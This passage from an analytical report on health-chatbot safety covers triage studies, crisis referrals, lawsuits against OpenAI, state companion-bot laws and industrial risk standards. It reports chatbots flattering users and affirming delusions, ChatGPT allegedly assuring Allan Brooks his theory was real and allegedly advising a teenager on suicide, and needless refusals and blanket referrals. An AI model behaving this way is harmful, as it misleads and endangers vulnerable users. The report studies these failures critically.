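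That 51.6% is 33 of 64 answers, and all 64 come from four vignettes about two illnesses. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) pointed this out in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They then tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on the same vignettes, using only one variant of each and running it twice per model in the three formats below. Diabetic ketoacidosis is a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin.

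| Share of answers less urgent than "emergency department now" | ChatGPT Health, original format | Six models, original format | Six models, patient's wording, free answer | Six models, patient's wording, one letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Asthma, symptoms only** | 15 of 16 | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| **Asthma, with measurements** | 13 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 4 or 5 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| **Ketoacidosis, symptoms only** | 0 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 6 to 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
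| **Ketoacidosis, with blood tests** | 5 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| **All four** | 52% | 17% | 50% | 21% |

The ranges appear where the two AI judges that converted free answers into letters disagreed. All the free answers they marked as too low advised the patient to be seen the same day, often with a condition, such as going to the emergency department if a glucose reading was high. The judges had to score the main recommendation, so they gave these answers a C.

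An earlier version of this reply argued that models perform better in natural conversation, based on an asthma case that Fraile Navarro's team had written with the help of AI. Three of five models recommended emergency care in at most 24% of runs when they had to choose a lettered answer, but in every run when they could answer freely. Across Ramaswamy's own 60 vignettes, the effect reversed, with accuracy falling from 81.8% in the original format to 78.7% with the patient's wording and free answers. The team withdrew the general claim.

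### What survives of each study

The 51.6% is not a reliable estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies, because the 16 variants of a vignette are closer to one question asked 16 times than to 16 different patients. Without the asthma cases, the rate would be five in 32, or 16%. Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested four textbook emergencies, including stroke and severe allergic reaction, and found no under-triage in 128 answers. That result has the same weakness, since it covers only four illnesses. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the hospital's announcement of the study, mentions the good results on clear-cut emergencies but not how few cases "more than half" is based on.

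The asthma failure persists, at least in part. In 28 of 32 answers, a man who had used his inhaler four times without relief was advised to wait a day or two. In one, ChatGPT Health described his raised carbon dioxide as an early sign that he wasn't breathing well enough, then explained it away. When the vignette gave only symptoms, the other six models also mostly did not recommend emergency care, whatever the format. But doctors disagree about this case. The doctor who reviewed answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not think the emergency department was the only defensible choice for someone who could still speak in full sentences.

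Another finding, which doesn't depend on letters or judges, concerns the banner with a crisis line's number that ChatGPT Health can show. The banner appeared in all 16 answers when a patient wrote of having thought about taking a lot of pills, but in none when the same message also included normal test results. Remarks from a friend or relative also affected the answers, though less than the study's summary suggests. In borderline cases, they raised the share of changed recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%, but 30 of the 32 changed answers stayed within what the doctors considered acceptable.

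Fraile Navarro's team did not test ChatGPT Health, which wasn't available in their region, so their results can't rule out a problem with it. They showed that changing the test format can move the measured rate from 17% to 50% on the same four cases. The change may come partly from what the models advised and partly from how the judges scored it, and the experiment can't fully separate the two. The same-day advice in the free-form answers was also more cautious than the "24–48 hours" that ChatGPT Health chose.

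Tests of other models confirm that under-triage rates vary. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, found that chatbots under-triaged 5.5% of psychiatric emergencies when the message contained all the relevant facts. For high-risk questions about breathing problems, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* gives rates of 8% for ChatGPT-5.5, 16% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 22% for Grok 4.1, each from 50 answers.

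None of these tests included a user. According to DHInsights, OpenAI objected that people are meant to use ChatGPT Health over several messages, adding context as it asks follow-up questions. Ramaswamy's team replied that a tool that fails with clear, complete descriptions is unlikely to do better with the muddled ones that patients give. Both sides are making assumptions about the conversation that they didn't measure. Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that 60% of free answers made the decision to seek more urgent care depend on facts the model did not have, and 37% asked the patient a question. A patient who checks his glucose and reports back may get better advice than any of these tests recorded, but Bean's transcripts suggest that many would not.

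### The same test on a tool for doctors

OpenEvidence searches medical literature to answer doctors' questions. *OpenEvidence Errs on the Safe Side in a Structured Test* (Jia, Omar and colleagues, 2026) tested it on the same 960 prompts. It under-triaged 12.5% of emergencies, compared with 51.6% for ChatGPT Health, and comments from friends and relatives had no detectable effect. But it was no better at recognizing cases that needed only home care, giving overly urgent advice in 68.0% of them, compared with 64.8% for ChatGPT Health.

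OpenEvidence also declined to choose a level in 65 of the 960 answers, while ChatGPT Health always chose one. All the refusals were for mild cases described by symptoms alone. A doctor who gets a refusal can examine the patient or order a test. The same refusal might lead a person at home to see a doctor, or it might leave them not knowing what to do, so Jia and colleagues are right to count refusals separately from correct and incorrect answers.

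The 12.5% is eight of 64 answers to the same four vignettes. OpenEvidence under-triaged 25% of emergencies when the vignettes left out measurements and none when they included them. That suits a tool for doctors, who usually have the measurements. Members of the public mostly write messages without them, so the tool's score in a clinic would probably not carry over to a version for home use.

Specialised tools also may not have better models. An article in JMIR, a medical journal, discusses a comparison in which general models outperformed the specialised ones from OpenEvidence and UpToDate on three measures. OpenEvidence attacked that research for "a massive undisclosed conflict of interest and irredeemable methodological flaws". Whoever is right, the main safeguard in OpenEvidence's intended use is the doctor, who reads the answer and can ignore it.

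### Confident answers and cautious readers

When no doctor checks a chatbot's medical answer, the person asking has to judge how far to trust it. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 people 15 short exchanges with a chatbot about chest pain, rashes, headaches, heartburn and a child's fever. The researchers judged five of the answers to be wrong, but no doctor checked their assessment.

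Participants noticed many of the errors, but far from all. Depending on the exchange, between 11% and 36% of participants considered the wrong answer accurate. The figure was 27% for the wrong answer about chest pain. People who felt confident in their understanding of health information trusted the answers about as much as everyone else.

Participants rated the chatbot's tentatively worded answers about as confident as its confidently worded ones, with averages of 5.0 and 4.9 on a seven-point scale. The confidently worded set contained slightly more wrong answers, which may have lowered its rating. Even so, providers can't rely on phrases like "probably" or "it may be" to make users cautious.

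A chatbot's own statement of confidence may be no more helpful. Weilnhammer's team asked for a confidence rating with each answer, and 95.6% of the ratings were "high", including those for all 23 missed emergencies.

### Whether warnings can replace training

Most chatbots carry a general warning such as "AI can make mistakes", which is the closest thing to an instruction manual that most users will see.

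Denecke and Gabarron found no clear pattern in how disclaimers affected people. Depending on the exchange, 50% to 89% of participants would have sought a second opinion after an answer with a disclaimer, compared with 41% to 88% after one without. Each exchange differed in several ways at once, so these ranges don't isolate the effect of the disclaimer. One answer to a user with heartburn was to ignore it because heartburn is "never dangerous", followed by a disclaimer that this was no substitute for a professional opinion. Most participants were not misled, but the example shows that a disclaimer can accompany dangerous advice without correcting it.

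Advice to see a doctor is more useful than a disclaimer, as long as it doesn't appear in every answer. In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) sent 227 real patients' questions to four models from 2024 and 2025. In 97% of the 908 answers, the model indicated that the user should consult a professional, although two raters had judged a third of the questions suitable for self-care or a later check. The wording was more urgent for more urgent questions, but a user who asks only one question can't see that difference, and one who asks often may learn to skip the advice.

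The best evidence on fuller warnings comes from *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026), which randomly assigned 500 people to see either an ordinary disclaimer or one of four sets of cards about the risks of language models. Some sets were specific to health, and some explained how the models work and why that leads to errors. Participants had to wait five seconds at each card, rate its importance and state whether they already knew its content, which few commercial products would require of their users.

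The cards reduced trust in chatbots for health information by 0.45 standard deviations, a moderate effect, and cards about health reduced it further. But on average, people who saw the cards felt no more confident about deciding when to rely on a chatbot, though this differed between users. Those who answered questions about AI correctly felt more confident after seeing the cards than similar people who saw only the disclaimer. Those who knew less about AI, and who started out trusting chatbots more, lost more trust but became no surer of when to use one. People who don't much enjoy thinking problems through felt less confident.

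Lower trust can protect people from bad advice, but it can also lead them to ignore good advice, such as to call an ambulance. Zhou and colleagues measured how people felt about their decisions, not whether the decisions were right, so the experiment can't show which effect is larger. Trust also fell more for some uses than for others. After seeing the cards, people moved towards ordinary web search for medical questions but still preferred a chatbot for emotional company.

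A radiologist learns when to doubt her software by working through cases and finding out which ones it got wrong. People don't get that practice from reading a warning, or from ordinary use, because they often never find out that an answer was bad. A man with a tight chest also won't learn from a warning that he should mention pain in his jaw. The chatbot could ask him about it, and the provider can test with real users whether it asks early enough for them to answer. A provider that relies on a warning instead should have to show that people who read it made better decisions.

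## Users at higher risk: children and people in crisis

A nine-year-old can use a public chatbot, and so can someone who has not slept for four days and is sure her neighbours can hear her thoughts. Testing whether a warning helps ordinary adults make better decisions would tell a provider little about whether it helps these users.

### Vulnerable people, moments and relationships

A vulnerable user is more likely than most to be harmed by a given answer. Sometimes the cause is lasting, such as being a child or having schizophrenia.

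Vulnerability can also be temporary. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former health policy analyst who had recently climbed Kilimanjaro. She had a therapist, parents and a best friend, but she confided her suicidal thoughts only to a chatbot. Her age and career would not have put her in a high-risk group.

Other users may become vulnerable through long use of the product. The Florida Attorney General's lawsuit, *Office of the Attorney General v. OpenAI Global, LLC* (2026), describes Allan Brooks, who began by musing about mathematics with ChatGPT. According to the complaint, the chatbot persuaded him over several weeks that he had broken modern cryptography and should alert government agencies.

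A provider can try to find out a user's age and check their current messages for signs of a crisis. But to notice what was happening to Brooks, it would have had to follow weeks of conversation in which many individual messages looked harmless.

Makers of specialised systems can screen their users. Suppose a clinic offers adults with mild anxiety an app that guides them through exercises. A nurse interviews each patient first, turns away anyone who has recently attempted suicide, and phones patients who stop using the app. The app's maker can test it on people with mild anxiety and leave the people the nurse turns away out of its safety case. A public chatbot doesn't screen its users, so those same people can use it.

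### The average user and the most vulnerable one

A requirement based on the average user can miss severe failures in a small group. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful answers to half of the users who write about killing themselves and to 1% of everyone else. If the first group makes up 0.15% of all users, the overall rate is 1.07%, and the chatbot would meet a limit of 1.1%.

Writing every answer for the most vulnerable person who might read it also does harm, because it leads to too many refusals. A nurse asking about overdoses, or a widow who wants to talk about her husband's suicide, would get little more than a helpline number.

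A sensible rule would depend on how much a protection inconveniences users who don't need it. Drug companies put child-resistant caps on bottles that mostly adults buy, because a cap delays an adult by only a few seconds. Users lose about as little when a chatbot stops flattering them, so the provider can make that change for everyone. Blocking a subject or asking for a passport is a much greater burden, and the provider should need some sign that the user is at risk before doing either. In both cases, the requirement should set a separate limit on failures among vulnerable users, and testers should measure those failures in that group alone.

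The duty should extend only to vulnerable users whom the provider can foresee. A provider that estimates how many of its users are suicidal can foresee such users, so this limit doesn't exclude them.

### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) gives such estimates. The last column below applies them to the 900 million weekly users the company reported four months later in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026).

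| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People a week among 900 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Suicidal planning or intent** | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.35 million |
| **Psychosis or mania** | 0.07% | 0.01% | 630,000 |
| **Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT** | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.35 million |

Some people fit more than one row. The share of users for suicide covers only explicit signs, while the share of messages also covers implicit ones.

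These figures show how many people in distress use ChatGPT, not how many it harmed. A suicidal user counts the same whether the chatbot persuaded her to call a friend or made her feel worse. Many of these people would have been in distress without the product. To estimate harm, researchers would have to compare their outcomes with those of similar people who didn't use it.

The estimates are also uncertain because the signs are rare. Suppose 700 of every million users show signs of psychosis or mania, and a detector finds 90% of them but also wrongly flags one in 1,000 other users. It flags 630 people correctly and 999 by mistake, so the raw count would be more than twice the true number. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve. The February 2026 update gives no new percentages, and the company does not seem to have published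 any since.

OpenAI also reported that a new version of its GPT-5 model gave 65% to 80% fewer replies that fell short of the company's own guidelines on these subjects, but it did not publish the original rate. After a 65% cut, 3,500 replies in 100,000 would still fall short if the original rate was 1 in 10, and 35 in 100,000 if it was 1 in 1,000.

### Agreeing with delusions

People with psychosis or mania often don't realise that they are ill. As Weilnhammer and colleagues point out, these users may go to a chatbot to discuss a grand plan or people they believe are persecuting them, and never mention mental health. A separate health mode could easily miss them.

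Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*, describes research by Jared Moore of Stanford University and colleagues. They analysed 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who said that chatbots, mostly ChatGPT, had harmed them psychologically. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, meaning they agreed too readily or flattered the user, for example by comparing the user to Einstein.

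All 19 people reported harm, so the study can't show how common such cases are. It also can't show how much flattery contributed to the harm, because it didn't include unharmed users for comparison, and they may receive just as much flattery. Moore concluded only that chatbots "seem to encourage, or at least play a role in" these delusional spirals.

The Brooks case suggests one way that a chatbot's agreement could do damage. According to the Florida Attorney General, a former OpenAI safety researcher examined Brooks's chat logs and found that ChatGPT agreed with him in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%. Disclaimers tell people to check a chatbot's answers. Brooks tried to do this by repeatedly asking ChatGPT itself whether his theory was real, and it allegedly assured him that it was.

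OpenAI's own tests support the concern about agreement. The company collected more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health and had an automated grader judge the replies. The GPT-5 version of August 2025 behaved as OpenAI wanted in only 27% of cases, and the October version did so in 92%. Because these cases were unusually hard, the failure rate in ordinary use was much lower than 73%. Still, the August version had been available to the public for weeks. OpenAI did not add mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for new models until October, although an update to its older GPT-4o model had already drawn attention to sycophancy that spring.

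### Missed and inconsistent crisis referrals

Weilnhammer's team ran its main test of 15 chatbots in March 2026. In 23 of 415 answers about psychiatric emergencies (5.5%), the chatbots under-triaged the person, recommending an assessment within 24 to 48 hours instead of immediately. In these answers, the chatbots often noted that the person was getting much worse, but justified waiting because there was no active suicidal intent or current violence. The 415 answers were based on only 28 written cases, and the researchers' margin of error for the 5.5% figure runs from 1.8% to 15.9%.

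Of the chatbots' 786 wrong answers, 763 erred in the other direction, treating cases as more urgent than they were. Chatbots that missed fewer emergencies also tended to exaggerate milder cases more, which suggests that much of the difference between them was in how readily they called a case urgent. Newer models were not clearly better at spotting emergencies. In four comparisons between an older and a newer model from the same family, the newer one did better twice, worse once and equally well once.

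People in crisis will usually give a chatbot less information than the test messages contained. Another language model wrote those messages, which included every relevant fact and had a median length of 564 words, whereas a real message might be six words long. The tests also used the underlying models without the extra safeguards that companies build into their apps, so the products themselves could do better or worse.

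Crisis referrals can be inconsistent even within one product. ChatGPT Health's crisis-line banner, for example, disappeared when a message included normal test results. A requirement for crisis referral should therefore include tests that change only irrelevant details in a message.

A correct referral also does less than a clinician can. Mehrotra, who worked on a study of chatbots' answers about suicide, notes that clinicians can hold people against their will to protect them, while chatbots mostly "put it right back on the person" by recommending a hotline (Fortune, 2025). In its February update, OpenAI announced a feature that would let adults name a trusted contact, whom the company could notify if the user seemed to need support. This would bring in someone outside the conversation, but only for users who had already named a contact.

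### Emotional dependence

Evidence on dependence is weaker, partly because dependence is hard to distinguish from simply liking a product. OpenAI looks for signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of the user's relationships, well-being or obligations. In its difficult test conversations about such attachment, the share of acceptable replies rose from 50% to 97% between the August and October versions of GPT-5. An acceptable reply encourages the user to spend time with other people. The test doesn't measure whether users do so.

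SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026) describes psychologist Mitch Prinstein's survey of more than 2,000 middle schoolers in one US state. More than half used chatbots, and about two to four children in every classroom said they would rather interact with an AI than with another child. This preference doesn't show that they depend on chatbots, and some may have turned to chatbots because they were already lonely. Researchers would have to follow children over time to find out whether the loneliness or the chatbot use came first.

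OpenAI says that teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, according to Levy (2026), *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*. But an average is a poor measure of a problem that affects a few heavy users. If 2% of teenagers spent five hours a day and the rest spent nine minutes, the average would still be under 15 minutes. OpenAI could publish the share of teenagers who spend more than two hours a day, which would be much more informative.

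### Safeguards that weaken in long conversations

In August 2025, OpenAI admitted that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows, according to *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”*. ChatGPT might correctly give a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent, but many messages later give an answer that breaks its own rules. This is probably because the model bases each reply on the whole conversation so far, and hundreds of earlier messages can outweigh its training.

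Long use would be risky even if the safeguards never weakened. If each reply has a one in 1,000 chance of being harmful, independently of the others, someone who receives 1,000 replies has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful reply. The 19 people in Moore's study exchanged an average of about 20,600 messages each. Most of the triage tests sent one message and graded one reply, which is very different from such long use.

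OpenAI reported in October 2025 that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations, but did not specify whether it was counting conversations or replies. If 95% of conversations contained no bad reply, one in 20 contained at least one. If instead 95% of replies were good and failures were independent, a conversation with 50 replies would have about a 92% chance of containing at least one bad reply.

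OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes an update meant to recognise risk that emerges gradually. Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI Improves ChatGPT to Recognize Harmful Intent Over Time* reports a 39% improvement in safe responses for suicide and self-harm on one model, GPT-5.5 Instant. This kind of safeguard is best suited to cases like Brooks's, because it can use a pattern that no single message reveals. It also requires the provider to keep and analyse more of what people confide. New York's S9051B may limit such safeguards by restricting the use of health information from earlier sessions with minors.

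### The lawsuits against OpenAI

Court complaints contain some of the most detailed accounts of these failures. They are allegations, and the plaintiffs choose which messages to quote.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in California in August 2025 over the death of their son Adam, who was 16. They allege that ChatGPT advised him on how to take his own life (Arshad, 2025, *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*). Their complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI*, includes claims of defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death. According to the lawsuit, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times in its conversations with Adam, six times as often as he did.

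OpenAI denies responsibility. It argues that ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, according to ThePrint's *In court, OpenAI says ChatGPT not to blame for teen’s death*. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI adds that the complaint quoted selected parts of his chats that need more context. Its filing also attributed the harm to "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use", Lawler (2025) reports in *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT*. The company's terms forbid using ChatGPT for self-harm and require minors to have a parent's consent. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, objected that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

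Both counts could be accurate. A hundred referrals don't rule out dangerous replies in between, and the 1,275 mentions of suicide may include many of the referrals. A month before this filing, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users showed signs of suicidal planning, which makes its argument that the use was unforeseeable harder to accept. But it published that estimate after Adam died in April 2025, so the estimate doesn't settle what the company could have foreseen while he was using the product.

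A California court has since coordinated a number of mental health cases against OpenAI into one proceeding. Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group that had already helped bring a dozen cases, filed four more on 14 October 2026 and expects them to become part of that proceeding (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and it named the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant. The Florida Attorney General alleges that the company marketed ChatGPT to families as safe while it encouraged delusions and dependence, and that tens of thousands of its users in Florida are under 13. After news emerged the same month that several states were investigating OpenAI, the company said ChatGPT now has more protections for minors and people in difficulty, as the Associated Press' *OpenAI hit with multistate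 probe into possible user harm* (2026) reports.

On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix write that the main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims, especially to parents, that ChatGPT is safe. The states also allege that ChatGPT encouraged suicide and paranoia, gave dangerous medical advice, and used flattery and imitated emotion to make people depend on it. They want courts to order changes to ChatGPT and impose penalties, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). OpenAI replied that it has already built protections for children and will keep improving them, and that nearly nine in ten teenage users turn to ChatGPT for learning, information, skills or productivity, Levy reports.

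The Raines have to connect ChatGPT to one death. The states' main claim is about what OpenAI told the public, so they may be able to win without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular suicide. A win for the states would therefore be weaker evidence about how often ChatGPT does harm.

### What twelve state laws require

Legislators have acted before the courts have ruled. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills across 37 states. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the companion chatbot laws that twelve states had passed by September. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in effect, while those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027.

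| Subject | Common ground | Main differences |
|---|---|---|
| **Products** | AI systems that hold ongoing conversations | Five states cover any bot that simulates human conversation, while most of the others require human-like features and a lasting relationship |
| **Disclosure** | All twelve require providers to tell users that they are talking to an AI | Some require repeated notices, and Washington's law also forbids the bot to claim to any user that it is human |
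| **Crises** | All twelve require a protocol for detecting suicidal or self-harm messages and referring users to help | Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require further steps when the signs are repeated or severe |
| **Minors** | Ten require extra protection, generally including limits on sexual content and emotional manipulation | Most require reasonable measures, while Connecticut bans offering minors a bot that is foreseeably capable of certain harms |

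In this comparison, only New York and Rhode Island lack extra protection for minors. The New York law compared here is an older one, and the later S9051B adds that protection.

The crisis rules contain two parts of a full requirement, a property and a responsible party, but as Tobey and colleagues describe them, they set no threshold. A protocol that detects 60% of suicidal messages and one that detects 99% could both comply. Oregon and Hawaii come closest to requiring evidence. Oregon's law requires clinical best practices when a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts, and Hawaii's requires evidence-based methods for measuring them. Connecticut's rule, however, could be too strict. Like New York's test for exempt bots, it sets no tolerable failure rate, so a strict reading could keep almost every general chatbot away from minors.

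The laws do more for children and for people who openly mention suicide than for adults who gradually lose touch with reality. Telling Brooks that he was talking to an AI would have made little difference, since he evidently knew that already.

### Estimating age

A provider can protect minors only if it knows, at least roughly, which users are minors. Most of the state laws apply when the provider knows or has reason to know that a user is a minor, which gives providers some incentive not to find out. Colorado and Georgia require commercially reasonable methods of estimating age, although Georgia does so only in proportion to the risk that a minor could reach features that may generate sexual content. OpenAI says it has built a system that predicts users' ages.

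Any system that identifies minors will miss some and misclassify some adults. Suppose 10% of a million users are minors, and the system recognises 90% of them but mistakes 5% of adults for minors. It puts 90,000 minors on the restricted version and misses 10,000. It also restricts 45,000 adults, who make up a third of the people on that version. If the provider makes the system stricter to find more of the missing minors, it will also restrict more adults.

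Those adults then have to prove their age or accept the restrictions. If they must prove it with a photograph of their face or an identity document, tens of thousands of people give sensitive data to a company that may also hold their most private conversations. Some adults have no suitable document. Others, including people in crisis who have told nobody else, may stop asking the chatbot questions they wouldn't ask under their own name.

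Predicting age from behaviour avoids most document checks, but the provider has to analyse how everyone, including children, writes and what they write about. In the October lawsuits, according to Bernard and Hendrix, the states accuse OpenAI both of collecting children's data without proper consent and of doing too little to find out which users are children. Legislators could ease this conflict between protecting children's privacy and identifying them by limiting how long companies keep the data they use to predict age and forbidding its use for anything else.

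Providers can also reduce the need for age checks by making the ordinary version safer. If the chatbot doesn't affirm delusions or discourage anyone from seeking help, a 15-year-old mistaken for an adult loses less protection, and an adult mistaken for a child also gives up less. Age checks would then matter mainly for features suitable only for adults, such as sexual content. A safer ordinary version would also protect adults like the 29-year-old Rottenberg, whom even a perfect age check would not have helped.

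## How safe is safe enough

Age checks and crisis referrals can make harm rarer, but a chatbot with a billion users will still hurt some of them, so someone has to decide how much harm is acceptable. Specialised fields have made such decisions for decades. Some set a target for how often a failure may happen. Others weigh the remaining risk against the benefit, or require every safety measure that is worth its cost.

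### Failure targets for aircraft and factories

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, grades failures in an airliner's systems by severity. Under its guidance for manufacturers, *AC 25.1309-1B*, a minor failure slightly increases the crew's work, while a catastrophic one kills two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. A catastrophic failure must be so improbable that nobody expects one in the entire working life of all aircraft of that type. Rabanser and colleagues give the FAA's target as one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

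The FAA began attaching probabilities to failures in 1982, as aircraft systems became more complex, and intended the numbers to supplement engineers' judgement. However low the calculated probability, designers must still assume that any single part can fail on any flight, and show that the failure would not be catastrophic.

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, has four "safety integrity levels". It uses one scale for safety functions that a plant rarely needs, such as a valve that shuts off gas when the pressure gets too high, and another for functions that run often or all the time.

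| Level | Rarely needed: chance of failing when needed | Frequent or continuous: chance of a dangerous failure per hour |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| **2** | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| **3** | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| **4** | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

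Suppose the pressure in a plant gets dangerously high once every 10 years, and the plant would explode if the valve failed. If the owner accepts one explosion in 50,000 years, the valve may fail at most once in every 5,000 times it is needed, which is safety integrity level 3 in the standard IEC 61508. *How do the requirements of IEC 61508 change*, by the automation company Omron, points out that the standard doesn't specify which level an application needs. Someone first has to decide that one explosion in 50,000 years is tolerable.

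### Weighing risk against benefit and cost

ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, has the manufacturer set its own criteria for acceptable risk and doesn't specify failure rates. The manufacturer reduces the risks it has found, then weighs what remains against the medical benefit. For the mammogram software, the benefit is cancers found early, and the remaining risks include missed cancers and needless biopsies. This works because the device's stated purpose limits which benefits count. A chatbot's provider could weigh almost any benefit, including help with homework, against the risks.

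British workplace safety law requires companies to reduce risk to a level "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, published by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces the law, divides risks into three regions: unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable. Risks in the middle region are tolerable only if the company has reduced them as far as is reasonably practicable. Under a court ruling that HSE quotes, a company may leave out a safety measure only if there is a "gross disproportion" between the risk and the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, with the risk insignificant by comparison.

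This test carries over to chatbots fairly well, because it applies to one safeguard at a time and doesn't require a figure for the product's total risk. If a chatbot asks everyone who mentions a tight chest whether the pain spreads to the jaw or arm, each user loses about ten seconds. A provider would struggle to argue that this delay is grossly disproportionate to the risk of missing a heart attack.

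### Why a target needs a defined failure and a defined exposure

The FAA calculates the average probability of a failure per flight hour by dividing the number of times it expects the failure to occur over the life of all aircraft of a type by the total hours those aircraft will fly. This requires agreement on what counts as a failure and what counts as exposure to it.

Researchers often can't agree on what counts as a failure in a conversation. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) tested how chatbots respond when someone with suicidal thoughts turns down a suggestion to seek help. The researchers held 150 conversations with each chatbot and counted particular behaviours, such as dropping the suggestion after the refusal or offering the chatbot as a replacement for other support. No single reply is correct, so they did not mark replies right or wrong.

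Exposure is just as hard to define. Everyone on an aircraft shares the risk of each hour in the air, but the risks of using an AI system depend on what the user asks. A thousand requests for poems, for example, expose nobody to the risk of bad advice about chest pain.

A provider could borrow the industrial notion of a demand, counting each conversation in which someone needs urgent care as one demand and each answer that fails to recommend that care as one failure. In the study by Weilnhammer's team, chatbots under-triaged 5.5% of psychiatric emergencies. For a gas valve, that failure rate would fall within safety integrity level 1, the least strict. The comparison is loose, since a day's delay is usually less serious than an explosion, and a safety integrity level involves more than a failure rate. The provider would probably also miss some demands. The valve's sensor detects high pressure,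 but the man who blames lunch for his tight chest gives the chatbot little sign that he needs urgent care.

### An absolute cap on harm

The simplest standard for a public system would be a fixed limit, such as one serious injury a week per million users. According to *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026), an editorial in a medical journal, OpenAI reports that more than 230 million people a week use ChatGPT for health and wellness advice. Among these users alone, this limit would allow 230 serious injuries a week, or about 12,000 a year.

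A regulator could instead limit the total harm from a product, for example to 100 serious injuries a year. But a provider could meet that limit by turning users away, and if those users went somewhere worse for advice, more people would be hurt overall.

That makes a cap a poor standard for health advice, but a good one where the output has no benefit worth weighing. The EU's ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material is close to a cap of zero, and applying it requires no comparison with an alternative. A cap can also set the upper limit of tolerable harm. Above that limit, a provider can't justify harm to a few users by pointing to the number of satisfied ones.

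### No worse than the alternative

A second possible standard compares the chatbot with what its users would otherwise have done. The result depends heavily on whether that is calling a doctor, searching the web or getting no help. In a hypothetical group of people with symptoms that need urgent care, suppose 65% seek it after asking a chatbot, while 90% would have done so after calling a doctor, 60% after a web search and 40% with no help. The chatbot then does better than a web search or no help, but worse than a doctor.

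| What they would have done otherwise | People | Would have sought urgent care | Seek it after using the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Called a doctor** | 200 | 180 | 130 |
| **Searched the web** | 500 | 300 | 325 |
| **Got no help** | 300 | 120 | 195 |
| **Total** | 1,000 | 600 | 650 |

The chatbot gets 50 more people to urgent care overall, but 50 fewer of those who would have called a doctor. If 400 people would have called a doctor and only 300 would have searched the web, the number reaching urgent care without the chatbot would rise to 660, slightly more than with it. The same answers could therefore pass this year and fail in a few years if more people used the chatbot in place of a doctor.

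The little evidence available does not settle the comparison. In Bean's trial, people using chatbots chose the right level of care about as often as people using whatever they normally would at home. The editorial describes a randomised trial of Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy, in which symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders fell compared with those of people on a waiting list. Nobody in that trial received standard therapy, so Therabot may be better than waiting but could still be worse than a therapist.

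Comparing a system with what people would otherwise use can also set a very low standard. Where the nearest doctor is a day away, a mediocre chatbot may still be better than nothing. A provider could then offer poorer people a worse product and still meet the standard. The standard would fall further if clinics closed because their patients had moved to chatbots.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

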